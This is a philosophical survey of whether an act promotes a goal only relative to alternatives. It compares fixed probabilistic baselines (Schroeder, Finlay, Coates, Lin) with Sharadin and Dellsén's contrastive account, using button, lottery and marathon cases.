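# Contrastive accounts of instrumental value: whether an act promotes a goal only relative to its alternatives

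## What is it for an act to promote a goal?

Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else. Philosophers contrast it with final value, which a thing has for its own sake. A traveller may value seeing her sister for its own sake, and value her train ticket only because it gets her there. An act has instrumental value when it promotes a goal, which is a state of affairs that somebody aims at. Most people would take promotion to be a relation between an act and a goal. On a contrastive account, an act promotes a goal only by comparison with an alternative, so the same act may promote the goal compared with one alternative but not compared with another.

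Philosophers came to this view while trying to define promotion, but it also matters outside the theory of reasons. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin uses it to dispute a claim he finds in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that gaining extreme resources would serve almost any goal a highly capable agent might have.

Sharadin begins with the example of someone who is out in the rain and wants to stay dry. Opening her umbrella promotes that goal, which gives her a reason to open it. If the umbrella is full of holes, opening it does nothing for the goal, and she no longer has that reason. She also lacks the reason if the umbrella is sound but she would rather get wet, because there is then no goal of staying dry to promote. If she has a sound umbrella and wants to stay dry but is standing under a canopy, opening the umbrella does not promote her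 goal, because she would stay dry anyway.

The reason in the first case is an instrumental reason, a consideration in favour of an act because the act serves one of the agent's goals. Holes would remove it by damaging the umbrella, and a change of heart would remove it by ending the wish to stay dry. The canopy also removes it, but leaves both the umbrella and the wish intact and changes only what would happen if the umbrella stayed shut. So even in a very simple case, whether an act promotes a goal seems to depend on something besides the act and the goal.

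Some authors write of goals and others of desires or ends, and Sharadin treats these terms as interchangeable. "Means" often refers to tools or resources in ordinary speech, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses it for actions or choices, which may involve such tools. Means can help bring about an end in several ways. Flicking a switch causes the room to light up. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, and registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it. Vaccination prevents a disease that might have interfered with the end. The article also includes means that have only some chance of helping, and most of the philosophical difficulty comes from these.

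### Promoting a goal without reaching it

Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, use two cases to distinguish satisfying a desire from promoting it. If you want $100 and somebody hands you $100, your desire is satisfied. If somebody instead hands you a ticket in a fair lottery with a $100 prize, the ticket promotes your desire, even though the desire is not yet satisfied and may never be.

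Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, argues against replacing chance with a stricter condition, on which an act promotes a goal only if the goal is out of reach without it. In the example, a driver wants to be home by six and has three routes. Timely will certainly get her home by six but runs through an ugly part of town. Compromise is prettier and gives her a fifty-fifty chance. Scenic is exactly as pretty as Compromise and is certain to make her late.

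If only indispensable acts promote a goal, the driver has a reason to take Timely or Compromise, but no reason to take either one in particular. She has no reason to take Timely, for example, because Compromise might also get her home. That is hard to believe, since Timely is sure to get her what she wants.

Schroeder thinks that there is some reason to take Compromise as well, so promotion cannot require a guarantee. To argue for this, he supposes that the driver also wants a pleasant drive. Compromise may then be her best option, but Scenic never will be, because it is no prettier and cannot get her home in time. Compromise is therefore a better way to get home than Scenic, whether or not she cares about scenery. The argument still works when Schroeder lowers Compromise's chance of success from a half to a third, a quarter and finally one per cent. He concludes that the standard for promotion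 must be very relaxed.

Schroeder's conclusion, that there is a reason to take Compromise, is about Compromise on its own, but his evidence for it is that Compromise is better than Scenic. A contrastivist will ask whether he could have reached that conclusion without the comparison.

### Some reason and most reason

The driver has some reason to take Compromise, but if she cares only about getting home by six, she has more reason to take Timely. A contributory reason counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. What one has most reason to do depends on all the contributory reasons together. People easily confuse the two ("there's no reason to go that way" often means only that another way is better), and several disputes about promotion depend on the distinction.

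Elson uses a raffle example in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* to show why both notions need a theory of promotion. Rhys has a reason to get a new bike, which is the prize in a raffle of 500 tickets. No tickets have been sold yet, and he is first in the queue. If he buys n tickets, his chance of winning is n/500. Buying all 500 gets him the bike, so he has a reason to do that, and buying none gets him nothing. But we can know that winning the bike would be a good outcome for Rhys without knowing how to assess his buying 50 tickets, which gives him a one in ten chance. Something has to connect the reason for the outcome to the act, and for Elson that connection is promotion.

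He ties promotion to reasons with two principles. Given that an agent has a reason to bring about some outcome:

- there is a reason for an act if and only if the act would promote the outcome;
- there is more reason for one act than for another if and only if the first would promote the outcome to a greater degree.

The first principle concerns contributory reasons but not their strength. The second ranks acts, and it implies that Rhys has more reason to buy 400 tickets than 300. The probabilities already put the options in order, so ranking them is much easier than saying where in that order an act starts to count as promoting the outcome.

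Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, observe that the easier it is to promote a desire, the more instrumental reasons we have. A relaxed standard for promotion therefore produces some strange reasons. For example, killing yourself would end your hunger pangs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia article reports that some philosophers deny that hunger gives you any reason to do it. Others reply that there is such a reason, but that it sounds absurd because opposing reasons outweigh it so heavily that nobody would bother to mention it. This reply is disputed, but it does explain how a philosopher can accept a great many reasons without recommending anything unreasonable.

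### Promotionalism, and who needs it

The umbrella case suggests promotionalism about instrumental reasons, the thesis that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of her goals. Sharadin reports that almost everyone accepts this thesis and that some philosophers treat it as true by definition. He adds that his own argument needs only the claim that if an act promotes a goal, there is a reason for the act.

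The name "promotionalism" has an older and narrower use. In *Promotionalism, Motivationalism and Reasons to Perform Physically Impossible Actions*, Sinclair applies it to a view about how desires give rise to reasons. He contrasts this view with "motivationalism", on which a desire grounds a reason for an act only insofar as the desire explains why the agent, in suitable circumstances, would be motivated to do it. The two views differ on Schroeder's example of Nate, who loves surprise parties and has one waiting for him at home. Going home would promote his desire for a surprise, so the promotionalist says that the party is a reason for him to go. The motivationalist denies that he has this reason, because he could not act on it: learning of the party would spoil the surprise.

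Sinclair sides with the motivationalist because of a different case. Bob wants to be the first human to reach the moon without technology. He would be far more likely to succeed if he could leave the atmosphere unaided, so promotionalism appears to give him a reason to do something physically impossible. A promotionalist could exclude impossible acts, but Sinclair considers this ad hoc without some independent motivation. The objection seems less damaging to a view that compares an act with the agent's other options, because there is then a reason to exclude acts that Bob cannot perform, since they are not among his options.

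Promotionalism about instrumental reasons does not imply that all reasons are instrumental. Philosophers who trace every reason to a desire are called Humeans, after David Hume. Schroeder introduces their view with two people invited to the same party, where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Humeans propose that all reasons depend on desires in the way Ronnie's does. But Ronnie desires to dance, and his reason is a reason to go to the party, so Humeans need an account of promotion to explain how the desire gives him that reason.

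The Humean's opponents also need an account of promotion. On a value-based theory, the ends we have reason to pursue depend on what is worth pursuing, not on what we want. Suppose a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. A simple desire-based theory implies that he ought to press the button that would start it, while a value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to. The theories differ about the end, but both allow that a reason for an end can provide a reason for the means. Both therefore need an account of when an act serves an end well enough for the reason for the end to count to some degree in favor of the act.

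Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, states the common ground as a schema: there is a reason for someone to do an act if and only if the act would promote some X of the relevant kind. For G. E. Moore and Derek Parfit, X is an objective value such as happiness or justice. For Schroeder, it is the object of one of the agent's desires, and for Stephen Finlay, it is an end picked out by the conversational context. Some philosophers doubt that the schema covers all reasons. They say the value of friendship mainly gives us reason to honour our friendships by treating our friends well, not to promote friendship by introducing strangers who might get along. Snedegar accepts that they may be right and claims only that everyone should grant that *some* reasons involve promotion. Instrumental reasons are the clearest candidates.

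### More probable than what?

Probability is the obvious tool for saying what the lottery ticket, the Compromise route and the 50 raffle tickets have in common. Write G for the goal, A for the agent and φ (the Greek letter phi) for an act. Then pr(G | A does φ) is the probability that the goal comes about, given that the agent does the act. Probabilism about promotion is the view that an act promotes a goal by raising this probability above some point of comparison, B:

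A's doing φ promotes G if and only if pr(G | A does φ) > B.

Sharadin and Dellsén use the example of a lottery with 100 tickets. Your chance of getting $100 is 0.002 if you do nothing and 0.01 if you buy one ticket. Compared with doing nothing, buying a ticket promotes your desire for $100 because it makes getting the money more likely.

The formula does not specify which kind of probability it uses. Suppose someone who wants a gin and tonic pours petrol into her glass, believing it is gin. The act is very likely to get her the drink given what she believes, but it has no chance of doing so given what is in the bottle. Elson takes the probabilities to be either objective chances or the degrees of belief of a highly idealised thinker. Sharadin and Dellsén leave the matter open and count this as a merit of their account. They also doubt that probability is always the right thing to measure,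 and replace it with a measure of how closely the world would match what the agent wants. But they too must compare an act's score on this measure with something.

That "something" is B, and it has caused most of the trouble. Elson remarks that probabilism is very intuitive but has been much easier to state in general than to defend in detail. Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, asks what we are comparing when we say an act makes the object of a desire *more* likely, as opposed to just likely. DiPaolo and Behrends, in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, call this the Baseline Question. The answer can affect whether an act counts as promoting a goal. Suppose a neighbour has offered you $100 for your old bicycle and is certain to pay. Buying the lottery ticket is a poor way to get $100 compared with selling the bicycle, though nothing about the ticket has changed.

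There are two kinds of answer. The first measures every act against a single baseline, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing, so each act either promotes the goal outright or does not. The second makes promotion contrastive by letting the point of comparison vary with the alternative under consideration. On this second answer, taking Compromise rather than Scenic promotes getting home by six, taking Compromise rather than Timely does not, and there is no further fact about whether taking Compromise promotes it outright. Similarly, if the woman in the rain has a canopy a step away, opening her umbrella rather than standing where she is with it shut promotes staying dry. Opening it rather than stepping under the canopy does not, because the canopy would keep her just as dry.

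## Why does every fixed baseline run into trouble?

Philosophers who want a single baseline have proposed several, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary cases like the lottery ticket. They give different results in odder cases, where the baseline rises to the level of the act or above it. Many of these cases involve buttons and a stranger who interferes, but one of the most damaging is about a man training for a marathon. The formulas below shorten pr(G | A does φ) to pr(G | φ).

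### Doing nothing

Schroeder's baseline, in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), is the agent doing nothing:

φ promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | the agent does nothing).

This test works well in everyday cases. In Coates's example, turning on the television to watch a game makes seeing the game more likely than doing nothing would. The test's result also doesn't depend on what the agent is inclined to do. Buying one raffle ticket promotes Rhys's goal of winning the bike, whether he had been about to buy ten tickets or none.

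In 2009, Daan Evers made two criticisms of using doing nothing as a baseline, which Elson reports. The first is that it isn't clear what counts as doing nothing, since we might describe the same stillness as standing firm or being patient. Elson doesn't think this is decisive, because our reasons may be equally vague. The second, more serious criticism is that on Schroeder's account nobody can ever have a reason to do nothing.

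Behrends and DiPaolo illustrate this with a case about Austin, who wants something to be true at a later time. Black has arranged things so that Austin will get what he wants if he does nothing until then, and won't if he does anything else. Doing nothing obviously serves Austin's goal. But it fails Schroeder's test, because the test compares the probability of success if Austin does nothing with itself, and 1 is not greater than 1. In Elson's more everyday version, someone promises to pay you £1000, but only if you do nothing for ten minutes. He calls the general problem the "sticky baseline". If promoting a goal means exceeding a baseline, an act that only matches the baseline can't promote the goal.

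A defender of Schroeder could reply that Austin has a reason *against* doing anything else, because anything else would lower his chance of success from 1 to 0. Doing nothing is then his best option. But he still has no reason *for* doing nothing, which is strange if a theory of promotion is supposed to tell us what we have reason to do.

In Behrends and DiPaolo's second case against Schroeder, Julie has one button in front of her and knows that pushing it guarantees that she gets what she wants. She doesn't know that if she leaves the button alone, Black will make sure that she gets it anyway. Her chance of success is 1 either way, so on Schroeder's account she doesn't promote her goal by pushing the button. Behrends and DiPaolo find this implausible, because if Julie does push the button, Black plays no part in what happens. Philosophers disagree much more about Julie than about Austin.

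### Not doing the act

Stephen Finlay (2006) compares the act with its absence:

φ promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | not-φ).

Austin's case is no longer a problem. His chance of success is 1 if he does nothing and 0 if he does anything else, so doing nothing promotes his goal. The baseline is also intuitive in general. If you are more likely to win with a ticket than without one, buying a ticket surely promotes winning.

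This baseline is weak because an agent who doesn't do φ could do various other things instead, and how well she fares depends on which one she does. Behrends and DiPaolo illustrate the problem with a case that has shaped much of the later debate. Debbie has three buttons. Pressing A or B is sure to get her what she wants, and pressing C is sure not to. She presses A. If she had not pressed A, she would have pressed B.

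Finlay's test needs the probability of success given that Debbie doesn't press A. She then presses either B or C, so:

pr(G | not-A) = pr(G | B) × pr(B | not-A) + pr(G | C) × pr(C | not-A)

Sharadin and Dellsén note that the example only works if "she would have pressed B" means that the probability of her pressing B, given that she doesn't press A, is 1. The baseline is then (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1. Pressing A also gives her a probability of 1, so on Finlay's account pressing A doesn't promote her goal, even though it gets her what she wants. If there were one chance in ten that she would press C instead of B, the baseline would fall to 0.9 and pressing A would promote her goal.

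Perhaps pressing A and pressing B are really the same act, "pressing A or B". If Debbie didn't do that, she would press C, and the baseline would fall to 0. Behrends and DiPaolo answer that we shouldn't lump acts together without a reason. We can suppose, for example, that Debbie thinks she has an extra reason to press A and so intends to press A in particular.

They give two arguments that pressing A does promote Debbie's goal. The first is that an act promotes your desire if it results in your getting what you want. The second is that Debbie has more reason to press A than to press C, which she can't have unless she has some reason to press A. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Debbie would also have more reason to press A than C if she had no reason to press A and a reason not to press C. So the case against Finlay rests mainly on the first argument, which Lin and Fischer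 both reject.

### The goal's intrinsic likelihood

Coates thinks that Schroeder and Finlay both go wrong by looking at what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. He compares Julie's case with a well-known kind of example by Harry Frankfurt about moral responsibility. In these examples, somebody stands ready to make an agent do something but never has to step in, because the agent does it anyway. Many philosophers conclude that the agent is still responsible, so the unused backup makes no difference. Coates grants that this is controversial, but thinks that promotion, at least, depends only on the actual course of events. His account is:

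φ promotes G if and only if φ makes G more likely than its antecedent intrinsic likelihood.

"Antecedent" means before the act. "Intrinsic" excludes outside influences. Coates gives the example of a fair die, which has a probability of about 0.166 of landing on three. If God always keeps the die rolling until it comes up three, a three is guaranteed. Its intrinsic probability is still about 0.166, because God's interference is not an intrinsic property of rolling a die.

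Coates treats Black's backup plan in the same way. The plan guarantees that Julie gets what she wants but does not affect the intrinsic likelihood of her success, which is below 1 because she might not push the button. Pushing it raises that likelihood to 1, and so promotes her goal. Debbie's intrinsic likelihood of success was also below 1, because she might have pressed C, however improbable that was, or the world might have ended before she made up her mind. Pressing A raised it. On this account, Austin can also promote his goal by doing nothing.

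So Coates gets the answers that Behrends and DiPaolo wanted in all three cases. But they depend heavily on the word "intrinsic", as Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, shows. In cases like Debbie's, the ordinary probability of success is already 1 before the agent acts:

pr(G) = pr(G | A) × pr(A) + pr(G | not-A) × pr(not-A) = 1 × pr(A) + 1 × (1 − pr(A)) = 1

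If Coates used this probability as his baseline, pressing A could not raise the probability above it. He therefore needs an intrinsic probability that differs from the ordinary one. We can judge how likely a die is to land on three from its shape and weight, but it is much less clear what we could use to judge how likely Debbie is to get what she wants if we leave out the buttons around her and which of them she is disposed to press. Coates himself appeals to the strength of a desire when he says that Julie might not push the button if her desire were relatively insignificant. But as Sharadin points out, philosophers usually understand the strength of a desire in terms of what the agent would do in various circumstances, and Coates wanted to exclude facts about what would happen in other circumstances. DiPaolo and Behrends also find the notion of intrinsic probability unclear.

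Sharadin's main objection concerns the desire to have no desires at all. Anyone who has this desire has at least one desire, so the probability of satisfying it is always 0 and no act can raise it. Yet Sharadin thinks that someone with this desire has a reason to undergo Buddhist training that would leave her with fewer desires, and that the training promotes her desire to have none. DiPaolo and Behrends reply that her reason may come from a related desire, to have *fewer* desires, which the training would satisfy. Either way, the objection applies to Coates's account and to any other that measures promotion only by probability, including a contrastive one, so it is no argument against fixed baselines in particular.

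Behrends and DiPaolo rejected the baselines of Finlay, Schroeder and Coates, and concluded in *Probabilistic promotion revisited* (2016) that nobody had yet offered a satisfactory probabilistic account.

### The probability just before the act

Lin (2018), in *Simple Probabilistic Promotion*, defends a simpler view, on which to promote a state of affairs is to make it more likely than it previously was. If pr₀ gives the probabilities just before the act and pr₁ gives them afterwards, then:

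φ promotes G if and only if φ causes pr₁(G) to be greater than pr₀(G).

Lin's view includes the word "causes" because a probability can rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. If another ticket-holder drops out of a lottery while I am making coffee, my chance of winning goes up, but my making coffee did not promote my goal. Like Coates, Lin does not ask what the agent would have done otherwise, but unlike Coates, Lin needs no special notion of intrinsic likelihood. Elson rejects Lin's view but finds it extremely natural.

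Lin's account can handle Austin's case, as long as Austin was not already certain to do nothing. His chance of success then starts below 1, and doing nothing raises it to 1. Lin replies that Debbie's original story doesn't say whether there was any chance of her pressing C. He thinks that if there was none, her success was certain all along and pressing A did not promote it, but if there was some chance, her success was less than certain and pressing A did promote it.

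Sharadin and Dellsén suggest that Lin should count only times at which the agent already has the desire. They imagine someone who doesn't want a fig newton today, but will want one in six days unless somebody tells him he has a serious fig allergy. In seven days he will receive a fig newton whatever happens. If he locks himself in a room now, he is less likely to hear about the allergy, and so more likely to develop the desire and then satisfy it. But locking himself in seems to affect which desires he will have, not whether he promotes them. Restricting the times is an easy repair, and their argument doesn't depend on this example.

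Their main counterexample is about Bertie, who wants to run and finish a marathon. He can begin regular training, sporadic training or no training. He is conscientious, so the probabilities that he will choose these are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. His chance of finishing is 0.95 with regular training, 0.20 with sporadic training and 0.001 with none. Before he chooses, his overall chance of finishing is therefore:

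pr₀(finish) = (0.88 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.20) + (0.02 × 0.001) = 0.836 + 0.02 + 0.00002 ≈ 0.856

If Bertie starts regular training, his chance of finishing the marathon rises from 0.856 to 0.95, so regular training promotes his goal. If he starts sporadic training, his chance falls from 0.856 to 0.20, so on Lin's account sporadic training doesn't promote his goal and even sets it back. Sharadin and Dellsén agree that Bertie has less reason to train sporadically than regularly, but they find it hard to believe that he has no reason at all to train sporadically, when doing so gives him a one in five chance of finishing instead of one in a thousand.

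I don't think Lin's answer is absurd. If Bertie's friends expected him to train hard and he started skipping sessions, they might well say that he had hurt his chances. But suppose Bertie is lazy, so we swap the first and last probabilities, giving him a 0.02 chance of training regularly and a 0.88 chance of not training at all. His prior chance of finishing is then (0.02 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.20) + (0.88 × 0.001), which is about 0.04. Sporadic training now raises his chance fivefold, and so promotes his goal. The answer has changed only because he was less likely to train regularly, even though sporadic training is just as useful as before and Bertie wants to finish just as much.

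Elson objects to this feature of the account in general, because he thinks an agent's inclinations are irrelevant to whether she has a reason to do something. He removes one of Debbie's buttons, leaving A, which guarantees success, and C, which guarantees failure. If the probability that she will press A is 0.999, pressing it raises her chance of success from 0.999 to 1, so on this account she has a reason to press it. If she is *certain* to press A, her chance of success is already 1, and the reason disappears. It also disappears if A gives her only a 0.7 chance of success and she is certain to press it, because her chance is 0.7 both before and after.

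This is particularly odd because we often explain why someone is certain to do something by citing her reason for doing it. If Debbie were certain to press A because it would get her what she wants, then on Lin's account that certainty would mean she no longer had the reason that explains it.

Elson reports that Lin sees the problem but replies that it is unclear whether an agent is ever absolutely certain to act. Elson objects that such a case is no more artificial than the version of Debbie's case in which she has no chance of pressing C, and Lin was willing to give a verdict there. The reply also wouldn't help with Bertie, because nothing in his story is certain. Lin accepts the awkward result in Bertie's case, which Sharadin and Dellsén describe as "biting a bullet". Elson explains that Lin thinks this may be worth doing if we can build a convincing account of reasons around the view.

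Elson suggests a defence that would make it easier for Lin to accept that Bertie's reasons depend on his inclinations. Suppose we add that an agent has a reason against any act that lowers the probability of a goal. Conscientious Bertie then has a reason for regular training, a reason against sporadic training and a stronger reason against no training. Lazy Bertie's reasons are different, but they put the options in the same, correct order. So Lin can say what Bertie has *most* reason to do. But the defence can't give conscientious Bertie any reason for sporadic training, and Elson concludes that it isn't worth having reasons that come and go with the agent's inclinations.

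### When success is certain anyway

Lin and Fischer answer some of the earlier cases more directly. They deny that anything promotes a goal that is already certain to be achieved. If they are right, Schroeder and Finlay were correct to say that Julie and Debbie promote nothing.

*On Promoting the Dead Certain* (Fischer 2017) argues for this from the Humean idea that we have reasons to act because our acts make a difference to whether we get what we want. In one example, a man wants to read a letter today. It is in his post box, and if he doesn't fetch it, his wife will bring it to him later today. He cares only about whether he reads the letter today, and fetching it himself changes only how he comes to read it.

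Fischer takes this distinction from Carolina Sartorio's work on causation. In his version of one of her examples, someone is stuck on a railway track as a runaway train approaches. You can flip a switch to send the train down a harmless side track, but if you don't, the train will derail before it hurts anyone. Flipping the switch affects the train's route but not the person's safety. Similarly, a hiker who only wants to reach the summit today has no reason to prefer any one of four routes that all get her there. The man who fetches his letter also walks past the bathroom, and Fischer asks why a Humean should think that causing the letter to arrive matters more than passing the bathroom.

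Behrends and DiPaolo appealed to the intuition that an act promotes a desire if it results in your getting what you want. Fischer thinks we shouldn't trust this intuition here. Causing something and making it more likely nearly always go together, so we can't use our everyday judgements about promotion to work out which of them matters when an act does only one.

A blog post about a draft of Lin's paper, *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* (2015), argues that any reason must have some weight, so it must be able to outweigh a sufficiently weak reason on the other side. Julie's supposed reason to push her button can't outweigh anything, because if pushing it had even the slightest drawback, she would do better to leave it alone and let Black give her what she wants. It therefore has no weight and isn't a reason. The blogger later added that the final version of Lin's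 paper includes this argument.

Sharadin and Dellsén disagree because they think Lin and Fischer tie promotion too closely to reasons. But they don't press the objection, because they think their marathon case works even if Lin and Fischer are right about certain success. Sharadin had also conceded part of Lin and Fischer's point in his earlier paper. Anyone who wants to have at least one desire already has what she wants, and he advises Coates to say that nothing promotes that desire. He distinguishes it from Debbie's desire because its own content guarantees that it is satisfied. Still, he accepts that a goal can be too secure for anything to promote it.

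I find the argument convincing for Julie and for the man with the letter, who will get what they want whatever they do. But Debbie can still fail by pressing C, and her success is certain only because she isn't going to do that. Suppose that pressing A costs her a penny and the other buttons are free. She should pay the penny if the alternative is C, but not if it is B, which would also get her what she wants. So whether her reason to press A has any weight depends on which other button we compare it with.

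A reader commenting under the blog post raises a similar difficulty. If either of two buttons would get you what you want, the reader suggests, you have a reason to press each of them, even though neither is necessary. The blogger replies that you have a single reason, to press one or the other. For Julie, the corresponding reason would be to push her button or not push it, which is trivial. On the same reply, Debbie has a reason to press A or B, which is not trivial because it is also a reason not to press C.

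### The counterexamples that survive

Austin's case is still an objection to Schroeder. Fischer defends Schroeder's baseline against cases where success is certain, but Austin's success is not certain, and whether he gets what he wants depends entirely on whether he does nothing. So by Fischer's standard, Austin should have a reason to do nothing.

The marathon case remains an objection to Lin's account and is also one to Finlay's. If Bertie doesn't train sporadically, he will either train regularly or not train at all. With the original probabilities, his chance of finishing in that case is (0.836 + 0.00002) ÷ 0.90, or about 0.93. Sporadic training gives him only a 0.20 chance, so on Finlay's account it sets his goal back too. This problem doesn't depend on Debbie's case, and Finlay can't answer it by saying that nothing promotes a goal that is sure to be achieved, because nothing in Bertie's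 case is certain. Schroeder's account does better here. If doing nothing means not training, the baseline is 0.001, well below the 0.20 chance that sporadic training gives him.

The table shows whether the act promotes the goal according to each account. The entries for Debbie use Elson's assumption that she would fail if she pressed no button.

| Baseline | Austin does nothing | Julie pushes her button | Debbie presses A | Bertie, if conscientious, trains sporadically |
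|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not doing the act | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intrinsic likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Probability just before the act | Yes, unless he was certain to do nothing | No | Only if she might have pressed C | No |

Under these fixed baselines, what Austin, Debbie and Bertie do does not count as promoting their goals, because the baseline is at least as high as the act's chance of success, even though each agent had a worse option. Doing nothing gives Austin a probability of success of 1 and anything else gives him 0, but Schroeder's baseline is also 1. Pressing A gives Debbie 1 and pressing C gives her 0, but Finlay's baseline is 1. Sporadic training gives Bertie 0.20 and no training gives him 0.001, but Lin's baseline is 0.856. Julie has no worse option, which may be why so many people are content to say that she promotes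 nothing.

The same problem can arise for any fixed baseline that is sometimes as high as an option better than the agent's worst. One way to avoid this is to set the baseline at the worst option, which is roughly what Elson does. Contrastivists give up the fixed baseline so they can separately compare sporadic training with no training and with regular training.

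## How is contrastive promotion defined and measured?

Sharadin and Dellsén reach their first contrastive definition by making a small change to probabilism. They drop the baseline B and put a second act, ψ (the Greek letter psi), in its place:

A's doing φ rather than ψ promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

This is contrastive probabilism, and it handles Debbie's three buttons easily. Pressing A or B rather than C promotes her goal, because the probability of achieving it is 1 with either A or B and 0 with C. Pressing A rather than B doesn't promote it, because both are certain to work. Bertie's probability of finishing the marathon is 0.001 with no training, 0.20 with sporadic training and 0.95 with regular training. Both sporadic and regular training therefore promote finishing when compared with no training, but sporadic training doesn't when compared with regular training.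 These comparisons don't depend on how likely Bertie is to *choose* each programme, so they come out the same whether he is conscientious or lazy.

Pressing A rather than *not pressing A* doesn't promote Debbie's goal, which sounds wrong at first. Sharadin and Dellsén reply that Debbie would press B if she didn't press A, so in her case "not pressing A" and "pressing B" describe the same course of action. That seems fair, but this one comparison still depends on Debbie's inclinations, as Finlay's baseline did. If she would otherwise have pressed C, pressing A rather than not pressing it would promote her goal.

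People usually talk about promotion without saying "rather than". Sharadin and Dellsén suggest that a plain claim such as "buying a ticket promotes my desire to win" is shorthand, and that in ordinary conversation the unspoken contrast is with not doing the act. By that rule, "pressing A promotes Debbie's desire" is false, which is the result they found unacceptable in Finlay's account. They could reply that when we are discussing three buttons, C is the natural contrast. Elson finds it clear that Debbie promotes her desire, so he still counts it against them that they can't give an outright answer.

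Sharadin and Dellsén also sketch a contrastive version of Lin's view, on which φ rather than ψ promotes a goal if φ would increase its probability more than ψ would. Sporadic training lowers Bertie's chance of finishing by 0.656 and no training lowers it by 0.855, so sporadic training rather than no training now promotes finishing. But both changes start from the same prior chance of 0.856, which cancels out when we compare them, so we are again comparing only the resulting chances, 0.20 and 0.001. Sharadin and Dellsén note that this version also abandons Lin's central idea of comparing only earlier and later probabilities in the actual world.

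### Goals that nobody can reach

Contrastive probabilism still ties promotion to the chance of success. That is a problem if people can promote goals that have no chance of success, as Sharadin argued they can, using the example of the desire to have no desires. *Checking the Neighborhood* (Sharadin 2016) instead uses the desire that none of your desires is ever satisfied, to avoid a side dispute about when a desire counts as satisfied. Suppose Agatha has this desire. If it were satisfied, one of her desires would be satisfied, so it wouldn't be satisfied after all. The probability that it is satisfied is therefore 0 whatever she does.

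Now somebody offers Agatha a pill that will frustrate a large share of her desires. Sharadin and Dellsén think that she has a reason to take it rather than a placebo, because it would bring her closer to what she wants. Contrastive probabilism can't support this conclusion, since the probability that she gets what she wants is 0 whichever she takes. Sharadin had earlier given a similar example, in which someone who wants to live forever can take a pill that adds a thousand years to her life. She can never reach a day on which she has lived forever, but the pill seems to help.

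DiPaolo and Behrends answer this example, like the one about Buddhist training, by appealing to a neighbouring desire. Someone who wants to live forever probably also wants to live another thousand years, which the pill would let her do. If she lacks that second desire, they no longer find it obvious that she has a reason to take the pill. They also describe someone who wants to have no desires but, if she must have any, wants to have many. Training that removed some of her desires would work against her wish to have many. They conclude that before we credit a reason to one desire, we should check whether a neighbouring desire explains it equally well.

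Sharadin accepts this advice but asks why Agatha has the neighbouring desire. Presumably she wants fewer of her desires satisfied because she wants none of them satisfied, so the impossible desire gives her a reason to have the possible one. If every reason depends on promotion, having the possible desire must promote the impossible one, and it can't do that by making the impossible desire more likely to be satisfied.

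Sharadin and Dellsén later acknowledge that this reply makes two contentious assumptions. One is that Agatha needs a reason for the neighbouring desire at all. Perhaps people who have the first desire just tend to have the second, which would make the link psychological, not rational. The other is that reasons for having a desire work the same way as reasons for acting. Sharadin has argued elsewhere that not all reasons involve promotion, but he relies on the assumption here because DiPaolo and Behrends share it. So the reply is good against them, but other probabilists can avoid it by giving up the second assumption.

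According to Sharadin and Dellsén, Lin goes further and stipulates that the agent has no neighbouring desire. The argument is then like the one about Julie's button. Lin thinks that if the pill is even slightly unpleasant, the agent has more reason to refuse it than to take it, so taking it doesn't promote the impossible desire.

Sharadin and Dellsén give three replies. They don't share Lin's intuition, and think a slight enough unpleasantness would be outweighed. They also imagine a second pill, which frustrates all the desires that the first one does and one more. On Lin's view there is no reason to take either pill, so there is equal reason to take each, which they find "bewildering". Finally, they say that even if Lin's intuition is correct, reasons from impossible desires might exist but always be outweighed by reasons from possible ones. The third reply is hard to refute, but it gives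 impossible desires a very small role, since they could settle a choice only when no possible desire was at stake.

Elson finds it "wholly natural" that there is equal reason to take either pill, and calls the dispute a stalemate. He thinks our intuitions about such cases are unreliable because ordinary people who have these desires have them for some further reason. Someone might want to live forever because she is afraid of dying or enjoys life, and either reason would also make her want another thousand years. It is hard to imagine her wanting to live forever without wanting the extra years.

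Elson looks for impossible goals that don't normally come with neighbouring desires. In one case, a man in Montreal wants to drive across Canada and watch the sun set over the Pacific, but the world has run out of fuel and he has only enough to reach Saskatchewan, about halfway. Driving there seems pointless. In two other cases, someone who longs to visit another star could get slightly closer to one by taking a lift to the top of a tall building, and someone who wants to gather 100 billion people in a room could gather 100. Elson thinks neither goal gives the person a reason to do this. He says probabilists can more easily explain extra reasons by adding neighbouring desires than their opponents can explain why so many apparent reasons are missing.

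The crowd and the star are weak counterexamples. A hundred people are only a billionth of the crowd the host wants, whereas Agatha's pill might frustrate half her desires. A reason as weak as the host's is hard to tell from no reason at all. The drive to Saskatchewan is a harder case, because half the trip is a large part of it. Someone who thinks partial success can promote a goal has to explain why it counts for so little when the traveller never sees the sunset.

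### From fit to expected fit

Philosophers often say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. We should change a belief that doesn't match the world, but someone whose desire doesn't match the world wants to change the world instead. Sharadin uses this idea to explain how an agent can get closer to a goal without making it more probable. He ranks possible worlds by how well they match what the agent wants. If someone wants six bars of chocolate, a world in which she has four fits her desire better than a world in which she has three. Worlds that differ only in who wins the next election fit it equally well.

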